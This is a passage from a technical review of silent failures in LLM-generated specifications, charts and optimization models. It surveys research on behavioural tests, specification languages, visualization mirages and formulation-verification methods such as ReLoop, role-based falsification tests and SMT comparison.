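An agent can also revise its code in a loop until it runs, without any specification. Gathani and colleagues argue that this loop removes programming faults but not silent failures, which produce no error message for the agent to respond to. They regard loops and specifications as complementary, since an agent could use a loop to write a specification.

The argument holds for a loop that reacts only to crashes and error messages, but agents also react to results that look wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested this by making the tools that agents called either fail openly or return a plausible wrong value. Agents treated open failures as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials and wrong values in 58.8% of 374 trials. They also wrongly reported problems in 26.8% of the 306 trials where the call had succeeded. A corrupted value also differs from a misread question,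 because an agent that has misread the question may find the wrong answer reasonable.

A loop can also include stricter checks. RADAR, which Yan and colleagues built, checks how the inputs relate to each other, what each step produces and whether the output has the required form. In September 2026, they compared it with another data-analysis agent, DS-STAR, on 1,054 tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RADAR had 289 silent failures (28.1% of the answers it delivered), and DS-STAR had 405 (41.8%). The largest drop was in data-transformation errors, from 12.4% with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR. The two systems may differ in more than their checks, but the result contradicts any general claim that a loop cannot reduce silent failures.

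The best reply to the researchers' argument is a loop that runs behavioural tests. Deleting the promotional emails, as in the earlier test of the email tool, would give the loop a signal to correct against even though the code never crashed. For a plan limited to 15,000 affiliate impressions a week, the loop would check every recommendation against that limit. For the $950,000 sales target, it would reject the message that the target is unreachable if the tool's own model predicts sales above that amount for any past week within the scope.

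Such tests depend on an interpretation of the question, so if the same model writes both the code and the tests, one misreading can affect both. For example, a model that takes "high promotional activity" to mean many advertising impressions will probably write a test for that reading, and the code will pass. A specification can contain the same misreading, but a person can compare a line such as "weeks with high impressions" directly with the question, whereas a list of tests may not state which reading the model chose.

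Behavioural tests examine the finished tool, so they can reveal a compiler that mishandles a correct specification. They also work when the tool has no specification. The argument establishes that the loop needs some statement of what the user wanted, whether as properties, tests or both, but not that named properties are the best form. The researchers did not run a loop with behavioural tests on their questions.

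### Whether users can make the corrections

Gathani and colleagues did not test whether the people who ask what-if questions can read and correct PSL, and they call such a test the essential next step. Research on other editable intermediate steps has had mixed results.

The largest of these studies suggests that editing can do harm. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people completed six everyday tasks, such as booking a trip or making a payment, with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent first wrote a plan. Of the 121 participants who could edit it, 104 did. On a five-point scale, the plans' average quality was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 to 3.7 with it.

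The average combines opposite effects. One plan had a step that combined two actions, so the agent carried out only one of them. Editing raised that plan's quality from 2.0 to about 2.35, and the share of correct outcomes rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. Three other plans were already perfect, and editing lowered their quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The PSL experiment excluded this kind of damage by repairing only wrong specifications. He and colleagues also found that many participants trusted flawed plans because the plans looked plausible. The tasks were not data analyses, and the model is very old. But a newer model may make the problem worse, because people would more often edit something that is already right.

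*MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a study closer to data analysis, found that people correct more when they can do it on the spot. Fifteen people built predictive models with an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Five worked from raw logs. Another five saw summaries of the agent's steps with warnings about suspicious ones, but had to make changes elsewhere. The last five could revise a flagged step in place, and they fixed 2.8 warnings on average, compared with 0.8 for the group that had to make changes elsewhere. Each of these two groups completed nine of its ten tasks correctly, against five of ten for the group with raw logs. The extra fixes therefore brought no visible gain in success, though a gain could easily go undetected in groups this small.

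Participants acted on some kinds of warnings more than others. They asked seven times for revisions to steps that had evaluated a model on only one split of the data, a fault with a standard fix. Unchecked assumptions about the dataset's columns accounted for 56% of all warnings, but participants revised only two steps and asked about one in response to warnings about what the data meant. Those warnings are closest to the silent failures described here, because responding to them requires judging what a column means or which rows belong in the analysis.

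Users may not need to read JSON to make such judgements. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents interfaces that show the model's assumptions as editable text alongside the code. *InterChat* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lets people select part of a chart while typing a request, and a study with ten participants found better accuracy on complex tasks. Selecting the relevant rows on a chart could be easier than writing out a scope, although that study was about expressing a request, not finding a mistake in a model's interpretation of it.

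Even a correct edit may have unwanted effects if the model then regenerates the rest. *VArify* (2026) describes a system that lets users inspect and repair the evidence behind answers about food science. It leaves open how those edits affect the regenerated answer and how much effort the extra checking takes. For PSL, a compiler could avoid regeneration by rebuilding the interface from the user's edited specification, but the user would still have to recognize that the scope is wrong or missing.

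## Charts written in specification languages

Many chart libraries draw charts from JSON specifications, which name the columns to plot and assign each one to a visual property, such as horizontal position, height or colour. In *Where LLMs Fail with Visualization DSLs*, Han, McNutt and Isaacs (2026) tested how well language models write ten of these specification languages, which are a type of domain-specific language (DSL). Some of the faulty charts used the right columns and displayed normally, but were wrong because the model had left out or misplaced a property.

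### From 1,230 attempts to 416 correct charts

The researchers chose nine established languages (Vega-Lite, Vega, ECharts, Plotly, Highcharts, Chart.js, ApexCharts, ZingChart and Frappe) and the recent, little-known ChartML. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus each attempted 41 charts once in every language. In pilot runs the models had handled simple requests very well, so the final requests included details that a reviewer could check, such as an ordering rule or an instruction to ignore a decoy column. The prompts contained no documentation, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

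The study, published in 2026, gives these counts:

| Stage | Charts | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,230 | 100% |
| Valid JSON | 1,222 | 99.3% |
| Displayed an image | 964 | 78.4% |
| Passed all 11 rubric items | 416 | 33.8% |

ChartML accounts for 123 of the 258 specifications that were valid JSON but displayed nothing. The models couldn't write its syntax and produced something closer to Vega-Lite or Highcharts, which ChartML's parser rejected every time. Excluding ChartML, 87% of attempts displayed a chart.

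The rubric has 11 pass-or-fail items in four groups: structure, encoding (which column controls which visual property), fidelity, and style and readability. Claude Opus 4.7 scored each image, and Han then audited the scores and the notes on failures. A chart had to pass every item, so small error rates add up, as they do across the components of intent. About 43% of the displayed charts passed all 11 items. If faults on different items were independent, a 92.7% chance of passing each item would give about the same rate.

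The other 548 displayed charts failed the rubric, so at most 548 failed silently. The number may be lower because a chart can also fail for a fault anyone can see, such as a legend that covers the title.

Han and colleagues decline to rank the languages or the models. Some languages support more chart types than others, and the researchers deliberately requested some difficult charts and included ChartML partly to see what happens when a language is unfamiliar. A popular language may also do well because models saw many examples of it in training, regardless of how well it is designed. The researchers use the counts to find recurring faults, which they sort into four patterns.

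### Faults that show and faults that look normal

Layout faults are usually visible. In one Plotly chart, GPT-5 placed the legend above the plot without leaving room for it, so it overlapped the title. Some Vega layouts cut off whole panels or legends, which is riskier because a viewer may not know that a panel is missing.

Failed workarounds occur when a language lacks the requested chart type and the model improvises. GPT-5 tried to build a radar chart in Vega-Lite from marks that don't support it, and produced a title and legend around an almost empty plot. Its substitute for a streamgraph in Plotly looked finished, but it stacked the layers from the bottom instead of arranging them around a central line. Someone unfamiliar with streamgraphs would probably not notice the error.

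Encoding mismatches are harder to see. One request to Gemini 3.1 Pro was for a rose chart (a circular chart made of wedges) of donations in Chart.js. The months were to run around the circle. Each wedge's length was to show the amount donated, and its colour was to show the channel (web, mobile or events), with the channels listed in the legend.

For a rose chart, Chart.js takes a list called `labels`, which names the wedges and supplies the legend, and one or more `datasets`, each with its own `label`, values and colours. It has no property for "colour by channel". Gemini put the months in `labels` and made each channel a dataset, which is a plausible layout for data in several series. In a rose chart, however, the legend then lists months, and the channel names do not determine the wedge colours. The researchers' repaired version has one dataset, with a label for each combination (such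 as "Jan-Web" and "Jan-Mobile") and a colour for each wedge.

The faulty version contains the right months, channels and amounts, so checking for them would not reveal the problem. The person who requested the chart could notice that the legend lacks channels, but a colleague who receives the chart in a presentation has no request to compare it with.

The remaining pattern is a missed default, where the model omits a setting and the library supplies a value that changes the chart. GPT-5 had to draw daily ferry boardings from Monday to Sunday in Vega-Lite. It correctly put the day on the horizontal axis and boardings on the vertical axis but left out the `sort` property, so Vega-Lite sorted the days alphabetically: Fri, Mon, Sat, Sun, Thu, Tue, Wed.

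Each point is at the right height for its day, but the line connects the days in the wrong order. Suppose boardings rise by 10 a day, from 100 on Monday to 160 on Sunday. The line starts at 140, drops to 100, climbs to 160, falls to 110 and ends at 120, so steady growth looks erratic. Most people would notice the error if they read the axis, because they know the order of the days. They would be less likely to notice it if the axis showed the stages of an unfamiliar sales process.

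### What happens when a property is left out

The ferry chart shows a limit of named properties. Vega-Lite has a named property for order, and a reviewer could have checked its value if GPT-5 had included it. GPT-5 left it out, so the library ordered the chart by its own rule. The reviewer would see a short specification with the right columns and nothing obviously wrong. The email interface, built from a PSL specification, lost its scope in the same way.

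Han and colleagues suggest displaying the resolved specification, including the defaults that the library applied when it first drew the chart. For the ferry chart, this might include the line "sort: alphabetical (default)". They also suggest error messages for misspelled or unsupported settings, which some libraries now silently ignore. ChartML's parser already does more of this, which is why the models' errors in ChartML caused only visible failures. The researchers tested neither suggestion.

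*Generating Statistical Charts with Validation-Driven LLM Workflows* (2026) describes a working system whose generated code keeps a related record, saving each chart with the filters, aggregations and row counts behind it. A record like this would help with the email tool, because a manager who knows the company sent 100 transactional emails would see that the chart used 1,000 rows.

A different remedy is to give the software enough information to choose better defaults. *Flint* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a chart language designed for both people and AI agents. In a Flint specification, the data specification gives the meaning of each column, such as `YearMonth`, `Revenue` or `Percentage`, and the chart specification gives the chart type and the columns to plot. A compiler works out the remaining settings and produces a full specification for Vega-Lite, ECharts or Chart.js.

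Stating what a column means prevents several misleading defaults. Software given only the number 20080101 may treat it as a count of seconds since the start of 1970 and plot 1 January 2008 as a day in August 1970. When several rows share a bar, Flint's rules add up revenue but average percentages. The data specification can also list a column's values in their proper order, which would have fixed the ferry chart. This matters for age groups too, because alphabetical order can put "over 60" next to "under 18".

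But Flint still relies on defaults, and a language model will often choose the types that determine them. If a model labels a column of percentages as revenue, the compiler will add them up. Every chart of a dataset can reuse the same data specification, so one wrong type can make them all wrong, and correcting it can fix them all. Even when the type is correct, the default may not suit the question. Flint adds up revenue by default, but a manager who asks about the typical order needs an average.

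In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested Flint, a chart language announced by Microsoft, on 315 machine-written questions about public datasets. Each model answered once in Flint and once directly in Vega-Lite, and another model scored the images out of 20 for relevance, errors, clarity and design. Microsoft's announcement, *Flint*, gives the average scores.

| Model | Flint better | Tie | Vega-Lite better | Average score (Flint, Vega-Lite) |
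|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 129 | 65 | 118 | 16.27, 15.91 |
| GPT-5-mini | 140 | 65 | 106 | 16.16, 15.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 135 | 70 | 106 | 15.91, 15.34 |

The gains are about half a point. For GPT-5.1, a gap as wide as 129 wins to 118 would occur by chance about half the time, so the reported borderline significance (*p* = 0.05) was presumably calculated from the scores, not the win counts. The test also provides little evidence about silent failures, since a chart of wrongly added percentages can look as clear and well designed as a correct one.

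A resolved specification could be hard to read because of its length. In a case study, Flint specifications were on average 85% shorter than the code that the libraries needed. A useful view of the resolved specification would have to put defaults that affect meaning, such as order and aggregation, ahead of margins and label sizes.

### Controls that do nothing

Flint covers only static charts. An interactive chart can also fail because its buttons, menus or sliders don't work. *Beyond Static Charts* (Rahman, Kartha and Prince, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,042 requests for interactive charts. Between 97% and 100% of each model's interfaces ran, but the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, passed all the checks on only 41.5% of requests. The checks covered whether the right controls were present, whether the chart plotted real data, and whether a model judge rated its correctness, readability and appearance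 at least 3 out of 5.

The researchers then examined 250 interfaces to identify the kinds of error. Some lacked the controls that the request called for. Others filtered the data wrongly, or used a column name that did not exist and drew an empty chart. Still others had the right controls but did not connect them to the chart, so using them changed nothing.

When a control isn't connected to the chart, users can mistake the lack of change for a finding. A manager who moves a price slider and sees predicted sales stay the same would naturally conclude that price doesn't matter. If choosing "Germany" from a menu leaves the chart unchanged, German customers seem to behave like everyone else.

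A behavioural test changes each control and checks whether the chart responds. Rahman and colleagues automated this test, but it wrongly failed some working interfaces because it could not operate unusual controls. A correct slider in a what-if interface can also fail, because a random forest's predictions change in jumps and a small movement may leave them unchanged. The test should therefore try values across the slider's whole range.

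The researchers therefore checked by hand the 502 interfaces that had passed in a sample of 1,000, and the controls worked properly in 493 (98.2%). The researchers argue that broken connections usually cause other problems that their checks catch, such as empty charts. This is good evidence that few unconnected controls get past the full set of checks. It does not show how common unconnected controls are among unchecked interfaces, and the sample came from a more careful procedure than direct generation.

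In that procedure, the model writes down the intent as JSON, proposes several designs, selects one, builds it and revises it up to three times. This raised the pass rate from 41.5% to 57.4% for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 12.3% to 37.4% for GPT-4o. Stating the intent helped GPT-4o, as did checking and revising the result. Its pass rate fell to 22.8% when the researchers removed the step that extracts the intent, to 27.4% without the structured JSON statement, and to 24.9% without the revisions.

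A test of a tool's controls is more informative when the tool can be compared with a working original. *Dashboard2Code* (Niu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models recreate existing dashboards, performs the same action on the original and the copy and compares the responses. This can reveal a menu that changes the chart in the wrong way, as well as one that does nothing. In July 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 79.4 out of 100 overall and 64.2 on the most complex dashboards. People who ask for a new tool usually have no original to compare it with.

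### Visualization mirages

Researchers described charts that mislead without any sign of error before language models were commonly used to write charts. In *Surfacing Visualization Mirages*, McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll (2020) define a visualization mirage as a chart that seems to support a message on a quick reading, but whose support disappears or becomes doubtful on closer examination. They exclude crashes and obvious glitches, because these don't convey a believable message. The term is broader than silent failure because it also covers charts that answer the right question with poor data and charts that readers misinterpret.

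The main example uses national statistics on energy use from 2000 to 2012. One chart shows total energy use falling sharply in 2012, while another shows average use per country rising sharply. Both changes appear only because most countries have no figure for 2012, and those that do are members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries with high energy use.

Suppose two countries use 100 units each and eight use 10 each, for a total of 280 and an average of 28. If only the two large users report the next year, the total falls to 200 and the average rises to 100, although no country's use has changed. A specification for a chart of either the total or the average could match the request exactly, so checking its properties would not reveal the missing reports.

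McNutt and colleagues proposed four behavioural tests for such cases, each of which changes the data and redraws the chart:

- **Shuffle** changes the order of the rows, which should leave the picture the same.
- **Bootstrap** redraws the records behind each bar at random, with repeats allowed. The bars should keep their order of height.
- **Contract records** cuts every bar to the number of records in the smallest one. The order should again stay the same.
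- **Randomize** mixes up which values belong to which category. If the chart barely changes, the original difference between the bars was probably noise.

The contract test catches the misleading total when the invented energy figures are drawn as a bar chart. Two countries drawn at random from the earlier year use 56 units on average, so the apparent fall to 200 becomes a rise. But the misleading average passes the test, because no pair of countries from the earlier year can average more than 100. Shuffling the rows would not catch the problem in the ferry chart either, because Vega-Lite sorts the days alphabetically regardless of row order.

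The researchers tried the last three tests on 600 simulated datasets, each drawn as a two-bar chart. The results generally became less stable when the researchers added outliers, increased the variation or reduced the number of records, as the method predicts. They did not establish how much instability should trigger a warning, so the simulation gives no false-alarm rate.

Later work mostly developed linters, programs that check a chart against a list of rules. *Mixing Linters with GUIs* (2024) lists linters for several chart languages, including a "Mirage linter" for Vega-Lite, and notes that their rules generally concern style or the use of data types. VizLinter, one of the linters listed, also proposes fixes. According to *MisVisFix* (2025), such linters need access to a chart's code and focus on its structure more than its context. *MisVisFix* instead uses language models to find and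 correct misleading charts from images. An image alone would not be enough to find the problem in the energy example, because neither line chart shows that most countries are missing from 2012.

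## Optimization models written from problem descriptions

People use optimization models to choose a plan, such as how many of each product to make, so a silent failure in one can lead directly to a bad decision. The model, or formulation, consists of an objective and constraints, written in terms of variables (the quantities to decide). A solver, which is fixed software, then searches the feasible plans, those that satisfy every constraint, for the best one.

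Suppose a car factory has 80 hours of labour. A sedan takes one hour and earns $20, and an SUV takes two hours and earns $50. With *x* sedans and *y* SUVs, the formulation is:

maximize 20*x* + 50*y*

subject to *x* + 2*y* ≤ 80, *x* ≥ 0, *y* ≥ 0

An SUV earns $25 per hour of labour and a sedan $20, so the best plan is 40 SUVs, worth $2,000.

A language model that writes such a formulation has to put every number and condition from the description in the right place. The solver doesn't check this; it reports "optimal" whenever it has found the best plan for the formulation, even if the formulation doesn't match the description.

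### Wrong formulations with the right answer

Benchmarks usually score a formulation by comparing its optimal value with a reference. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ORGEval*, use a car factory to show how this can mislead. Suppose a language model adds the constraint *x* + *y* ≤ 40, a limit on the number of cars that the description doesn't contain. The best plan has only 40 cars anyway, so the faulty formulation also gives 40 SUVs and $2,000. With 200 hours of labour, the correct formulation gives 100 SUVs, worth $5,000, while the faulty one still gives 40. (In the published example a sedan earns $30. The factory would then do better with 80 sedans, worth $2,400, and the first comparison would already have exposed the error.)

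Companies often reuse a formulation with new data, so an error like this can stay hidden until the factory expands.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (October 2026), in *ORSMT*, measured how often comparing optimal values misses an error. They made small edits to formulations, such as deleting a constraint or changing a coefficient, and proved that 10,781 of the edited versions differed from the originals. Comparing optimal values missed 4,721 of them (43.8%), including more than half of those with a deleted constraint. The rate could differ for mistakes that language models make.

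Wang and colleagues instead compare the structure of two formulations. They draw each as a graph, with a node for every variable and constraint and links labeled with the coefficients, and check whether the graphs match apart from names and order. The extra 40-car limit adds a node, so the graphs differ whatever the data. But this method rejects formulations with harmless differences, such as a redundant constraint. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, graph comparison caught all 562 formulations that were not equivalent to the original but rejected 499 of the 787 that were. The method also requires a correct formulation to compare with, which someone asking for a new one doesn't have.

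### How many formulations solve but are wrong

The widest reported gap is in *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a benchmark of 190 retail problems. In each, a retailer decides what to order and when, subject to interacting limits on storage, shelf life, supply and delivery times. In February 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote formulations that produced a feasible plan for 91.1% of the problems, but only 0.5% (one problem) matched the reference. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 72.1% and 22.6%. Newer models have since replaced both.

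One common mistake was getting the direction of substitution between products wrong. The description lets premium stock serve customers who wanted the basic product, but not the reverse. In pilot runs with four language models, about 35% of attempts made this mistake. The resulting formulation can still be solved and gives a plausible cost.

Some of the mismatches may come from defensible readings of the prompts, which deliberately leave out equations and boundary conditions, while the reference follows particular conventions. For example, the reference charges no holding cost for stock in its last period of shelf life. A formulation that charges this cost would probably fail, because the optimal value has to be within 0.01% of the reference. But widening the tolerance to 1% raises the scores only to 3.7% for DeepSeek and 26.8% for Claude, so small differences in convention don't explain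 most of the gap.

The gap also depends heavily on the kind of problem. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (May 2026) tested three language models on 100 combinatorial problems, many of them well known, such as scheduling and packing. The language models wrote the constraints in Python for the OR-Tools solver. Of the solutions returned, 89.3% were correct for GPT-5.3-Codex, 87.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 83.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the same model that got one retail problem right.

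When the prompt also asked for an efficient search, the share of DeepSeek's returned solutions that were correct fell to 67.8%. One recurring cause was that language models added bounds to narrow the search without checking that the bounds were valid, the same kind of error as the 40-car limit.

Error rates on older benchmarks are less certain because many of the reference annotations are wrong. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a 2026 survey, reports that 15% to 54% are faulty, with the highest share in IndustryOR, a set of 100 industrial problems.

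### Testing whether the answer depends on each number

ReLoop is also the name of the system that Lian and colleagues propose for finding and repairing silent failures. It includes a behavioural test that needs no reference. If a constraint or a cost is really in the formulation, an extreme change to its number should move the optimal value. The system multiplies a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, solves again, and computes

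*r* = |*z*′ − *z*| / |*z*|

where *z* is the original optimal value and *z*′ the new one. If *r* is below 5%, the system treats the constraint as probably missing and asks the language model to repair the formulation. Between 5% and 30% it only records the result, and above 30% the constraint passes. It tests the terms of the objective in the same way.

In the car factory, the test cuts labour from 80 hours to 0.08. Revenue falls from $2,000 to $2, so the labour limit passes. If the language model had left out that limit but kept another limit on production, revenue would not have changed, and the test would have flagged the omission. The test doesn't catch the invented 40-car limit because it checks only for omissions.

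The test can also flag a correct formulation. Suppose the factory has a storage yard for 50,000 cars. Multiplying the capacity by 0.001 leaves room for 50, still more than the 40 SUVs in the plan. Revenue stays the same, so the test flags the storage constraint as missing even though the formulation includes it.

On 203 problems from MAMO-ComplexLP, a public benchmark, the test and the repairs it triggered raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%, fixing 11 formulations and breaking two. On the retail problems, Claude's share that matched the reference rose from 22.6% to 31.1%. The whole increase came from a prompt that made Claude set out the variables, constraints and objective before writing code, and the test and repairs did not raise the share further.

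The full system also repairs crashes and infeasible formulations. With the full system, all of Claude's retail formulations produced a plan, but only 31.1% were correct. The share that produced a plan but were wrong rose from about 50% to 69%, so much of the repair had turned visible failures into silent ones.

A safeguard probably limits which errors the repair step can fix. The system undoes any repair that moves the optimal value by more than 4%, on the assumption that a large shift means the repair did damage. But correcting a badly wrong formulation should also cause a large shift. On IndustryOR, 47% of the formulations that ran were more than 10% away from the reference value, so the rule as described would reject any repair that fixed one of them in a single step.

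### Tests based on the role of each number

The false alarms arise because the size of a correct response depends on the data. The direction of the response is more predictable, so Li and Hai used it in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (July 2026) to design tests that every correct formulation must pass.

They start by listing every number in the description as a "slot" with a type. The types are capacity, requirement (a minimum), rate (an amount per unit), cost, reward and ratio (a share of a total). Where it applies, the slot also records which product or activity the number belongs to. The car factory has five slots:

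| Number | Type | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | Capacity | |
| 1 hour | Rate | Sedan |
| 2 hours | Rate | SUV |
| $20 | Reward | Sedan |
| $50 | Reward | SUV |

The list also records that the goal is to maximize. Like the properties in PSL, the list states part of the intent in a form a person can check.

A formulation is role-faithful if it has the right goal and uses each number unaltered and only where its type allows. A capacity may appear only as the upper limit of one constraint, and a requirement only as a lower limit. A rate may appear only as the coefficient of its own product in one constraint, and a reward only as the coefficient of its own product in the objective.

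The **direction test** raises a capacity and checks that the optimal value doesn't get worse. Any plan that is feasible with 80 hours of labour is also feasible with 161, so the best revenue with 161 hours can't be lower than with 80. This holds whatever the other numbers are, even if the capacity doesn't affect the plan at all, so the storage yard causes no false alarm.

Now suppose that dealers will take at most 60 cars in total, and that the language model reverses the labour constraint, writing *x* + 2*y* ≥ 80. The solver recommends 60 SUVs, worth $3,000, which would take 120 hours. When the test raises the 80 to 161, the formulation becomes infeasible because no plan with at most 60 cars can use that much labour. Making more labour available should never worsen the result, so the formulation must be wrong. In the correct version, the same change raises revenue from $2,000 to $3,000.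 A smaller change can miss the error. If the test had raised the 80 only to 90, the faulty formulation would have stayed at $3,000 and passed.

The **curvature test** checks that extra capacity brings steady or diminishing returns. Averaging the best plans for 40 and 120 hours gives a plan that needs at most 80 hours and earns the average of their revenues, so the best plan for 80 hours must earn at least that much. A formulation that mistakenly used the number of available labour hours as the revenue per SUV would give $800, $3,200 and $7,200 for 40, 80 and 120 hours. It passes the direction test but fails the curvature test, because $3,200 is less than $4,000, the average of $800 and $7,200. The test lets the variables take fractional values because averaging can produce half a car.

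The **limit test** raises one product's labour requirement so high that the factory cannot make it, then checks that the result equals the result of banning that product. If an SUV took a million hours, the factory would make 80 sedans, worth $1,600, just as it would if SUVs were banned. Suppose the language model had swapped the two labour rates. Raising the SUV's rate would then rule out sedans instead, and the formulation would give 80 SUVs, worth $4,000. Banning SUVs in the same formulation would give 40 sedans, worth $800, and this difference would expose the swap.

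The **exchange test** swaps all the numbers of two products that play the same part in the problem and checks that the optimal value stays the same. Suppose sedans take one hour and earn $20, SUVs take two hours and earn $50, and the optimal value is $2,000. Swapping these numbers only exchanges the products' names, so the optimal value must still be $2,000. A formulation that mistakenly multiplies the SUV's revenue by ten fails the test because it gives $20,000 before the swap and $16,000 after it.

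Li and Hai prove that every role-faithful formulation passes these tests, so a failure proves that the formulation and the list of slots disagree. But a wrong formulation can also pass. The car formulation with the invented 40-car limit passes all four tests because it uses the five listed numbers correctly. Their modelling format offers some protection, because constraints have to refer to slots instead of containing numbers such as 40. A limit that appears nowhere in the description should therefore fail a format check before any test runs.

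### What the tests caught

Li and Hai ran the tests on 326 reference formulations from NL4OPT, a public set of short word problems. The tests flagged none of the formulations, while Li and Hai's own version of ReLoop's threshold rule flagged 54.9%. The proofs already imply that the tests would flag none, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software implements the tests correctly.

They then planted single errors in the same formulations, making 6,947 faulty versions. Some of the tests are stronger when a reference formulation is available, so the table gives detection rates with and without one:

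| Planted error | Tests with a reference | Tests without a reference | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Maximize and minimize confused | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
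| No error | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |

Li and Hai call the errors in the first five rows core errors. With a reference, the tests caught 56.1% of them, including every confusion of maximizing with minimizing, which the software can find by comparing one word. Without a reference, as when someone asks for a new formulation, the rates in the table imply that the tests would catch about 29% of core errors.

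The threshold rule flags more faulty formulations in most rows, but it also flags more than half of the correct ones. It flags 63.6% of formulations with a reversed constraint, so its flags are little evidence of that error. It does much better on omissions, which it was designed to find.

Another headline figure, a 70.0% detection rate, covers only cases where software has certified that a test's precondition holds. The limit test, for example, makes sense only if some feasible plan remains once the product is banned. For the five kinds of error whose tests depend on such conditions, the tests caught 70.0% of the 1,515 faulty versions where the condition held and 23.5% of the 2,162 where it didn't, or about 43% overall.

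Of 5,545 faulty formulations, 1,321 had the same optimal value as the correct formulation, so comparing answers would have missed them all. The tests flagged 40.4% of these 1,321.

### Errors that no such test can see

Li and Hai prove that tests of this kind cannot detect some errors. For example, doubling every revenue doesn't change any of the comparisons. They call this error harmless because the recommended plan stays the same, which is true for someone who only needs the plan. But a manager who puts the reported revenue in a budget would enter twice the correct amount.

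An added constraint also goes undetected if it doesn't affect the result at any tested value. Testing more extreme values can reveal more such constraints, but no finite set of tests covers them all.

A formulation with a unit error in a single number, such as minutes entered as hours, passes every test that changes one number at a time, because it behaves exactly like a correct formulation of a slightly different problem. Only the exchange test can catch the error, and only if another product has the same role in the problem.

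Omitted constraints are the most serious gap. If the formulation has no storage limit, changing the storage capacity doesn't change the result, and the direction test accepts an unchanged result. Li and Hai have a test that catches omissions by setting a limit to an extreme value where the correct problem has no feasible plan, then checking that the formulation has none either. But establishing that the correct problem has no feasible plan requires a reference, so without one the tests caught no omissions.

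Li and Hai's format partly makes up for this by rejecting formulations that leave out a listed number, but that check can't catch a missing condition that has no number of its own. In one example, a bakery chain chooses which depots to open, and a depot can ship only if it is open. The correct plan costs $2,760 a week. When Li and Hai deleted the constraint that tied shipments from the Brook depot to opening it, the cost fell to $2,150 and every test passed. The $610 saving equals Brook's operating cost, so the plan apparently ships from Brook without the chain paying to open it. Li and Hai note that comparing optimal values would catch this, but the chain would already need to know the correct cost.

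### When the list of slots is wrong

The experiments with planted errors used slots from human annotations. In practice, a language model has to extract the slots from the description, and an extraction mistake can make a correct formulation fail.

Suppose the extraction step labels the SUV's two hours as a capacity. Under the direction test, increasing that number should then help. But raising it from two to five cuts revenue from $2,000 to $1,600, because the factory switches to sedans, and the test flags a correct formulation. The mathematics is still right, since the formulation and the list do disagree, but the mistake is in the list.

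Li and Hai measured how often this happens, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, both to extract the slots and to write the formulations. On NL4OPT, 562 formulations gave the right answer, and the tests flagged 155 of them. A language model reviewed each flag, and people checked every case classed as a true violation or as uncertain, along with a sample of the rest:

| Finding | Flags | Share |
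|---|---|---|
| The flag named a real error | 5 | 3.2% |
| The flag was mistaken, but the formulation had another error | 31 | 20.0% |
| The formulation was correct and the slots were wrong | 119 | 76.8% |

Only 23.2% of these flags were on formulations with a real defect, and the stated reason was wrong for most of those. The usual mistakes were labelling a rate as a requirement or capacity, treating a cost as part of the objective when it belonged in a budget limit, and naming products in more detail than the variables did.

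The 23.2% covers only formulations with right answers, so it doesn't measure the tests' overall accuracy. The tests raised 416 flags on NL4OPT, 261 of them on formulations with wrong answers. Another 36 were on defective formulations with right answers, so about 71% of all flags were on faulty formulations, if the benchmark's answers are correct.

Li and Hai also tried skipping a test when the formulation used a number somewhere other than where its label implied. This cut the number of flags on correct answers from 155 to 13. But the tests then caught 15.9% of wrong answers, down from 27.6%, because a number in an unexpected place is sometimes a real error.

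A person might settle many of these disagreements quickly. Someone who knows the factory can see without reading any equations that "2 hours per SUV" is not a capacity. Li and Hai did not test whether users can correct the list. They suggest extracting it several times and taking a vote, but a vote would not remove a misreading that the language model repeats.

### Comparing all feasible plans

An optimization solver finds the best plan, but two formulations can have the same best plan and still differ on thousands of others. ORSMT, built by Zhang and colleagues, compares formulations across all plans. It uses an SMT solver, software that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. For two formulations *A* and *B*, it looks for a plan that *A* allows and *B* forbids, and then for one that *B* allows and *A* forbids. If neither exists, the formulations allow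 the same plans. ORSMT also checks whether they rank those plans in the same order.

For the car factory, the SMT solver could return a plan to build 50 sedans. The plan needs 50 hours, so the correct formulation allows it, but the incorrect formulation's 40-car limit forbids it. The plan exposes the error even though both formulations recommend 40 SUVs, and it gives the user a concrete case to judge.

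In practice, there is usually no correct formulation to compare with, so ORSMT compares the mathematics and the code that the language model wrote for the same problem. In one benchmark problem, a toy factory chooses how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make. The mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan under either version was to make only 89 trains, so both gave a profit of 623, which matched the benchmark's answer. ReLoop passed the code, but ORSMT found a plan with one plane and no boats that the mathematics allowed and the code forbade.

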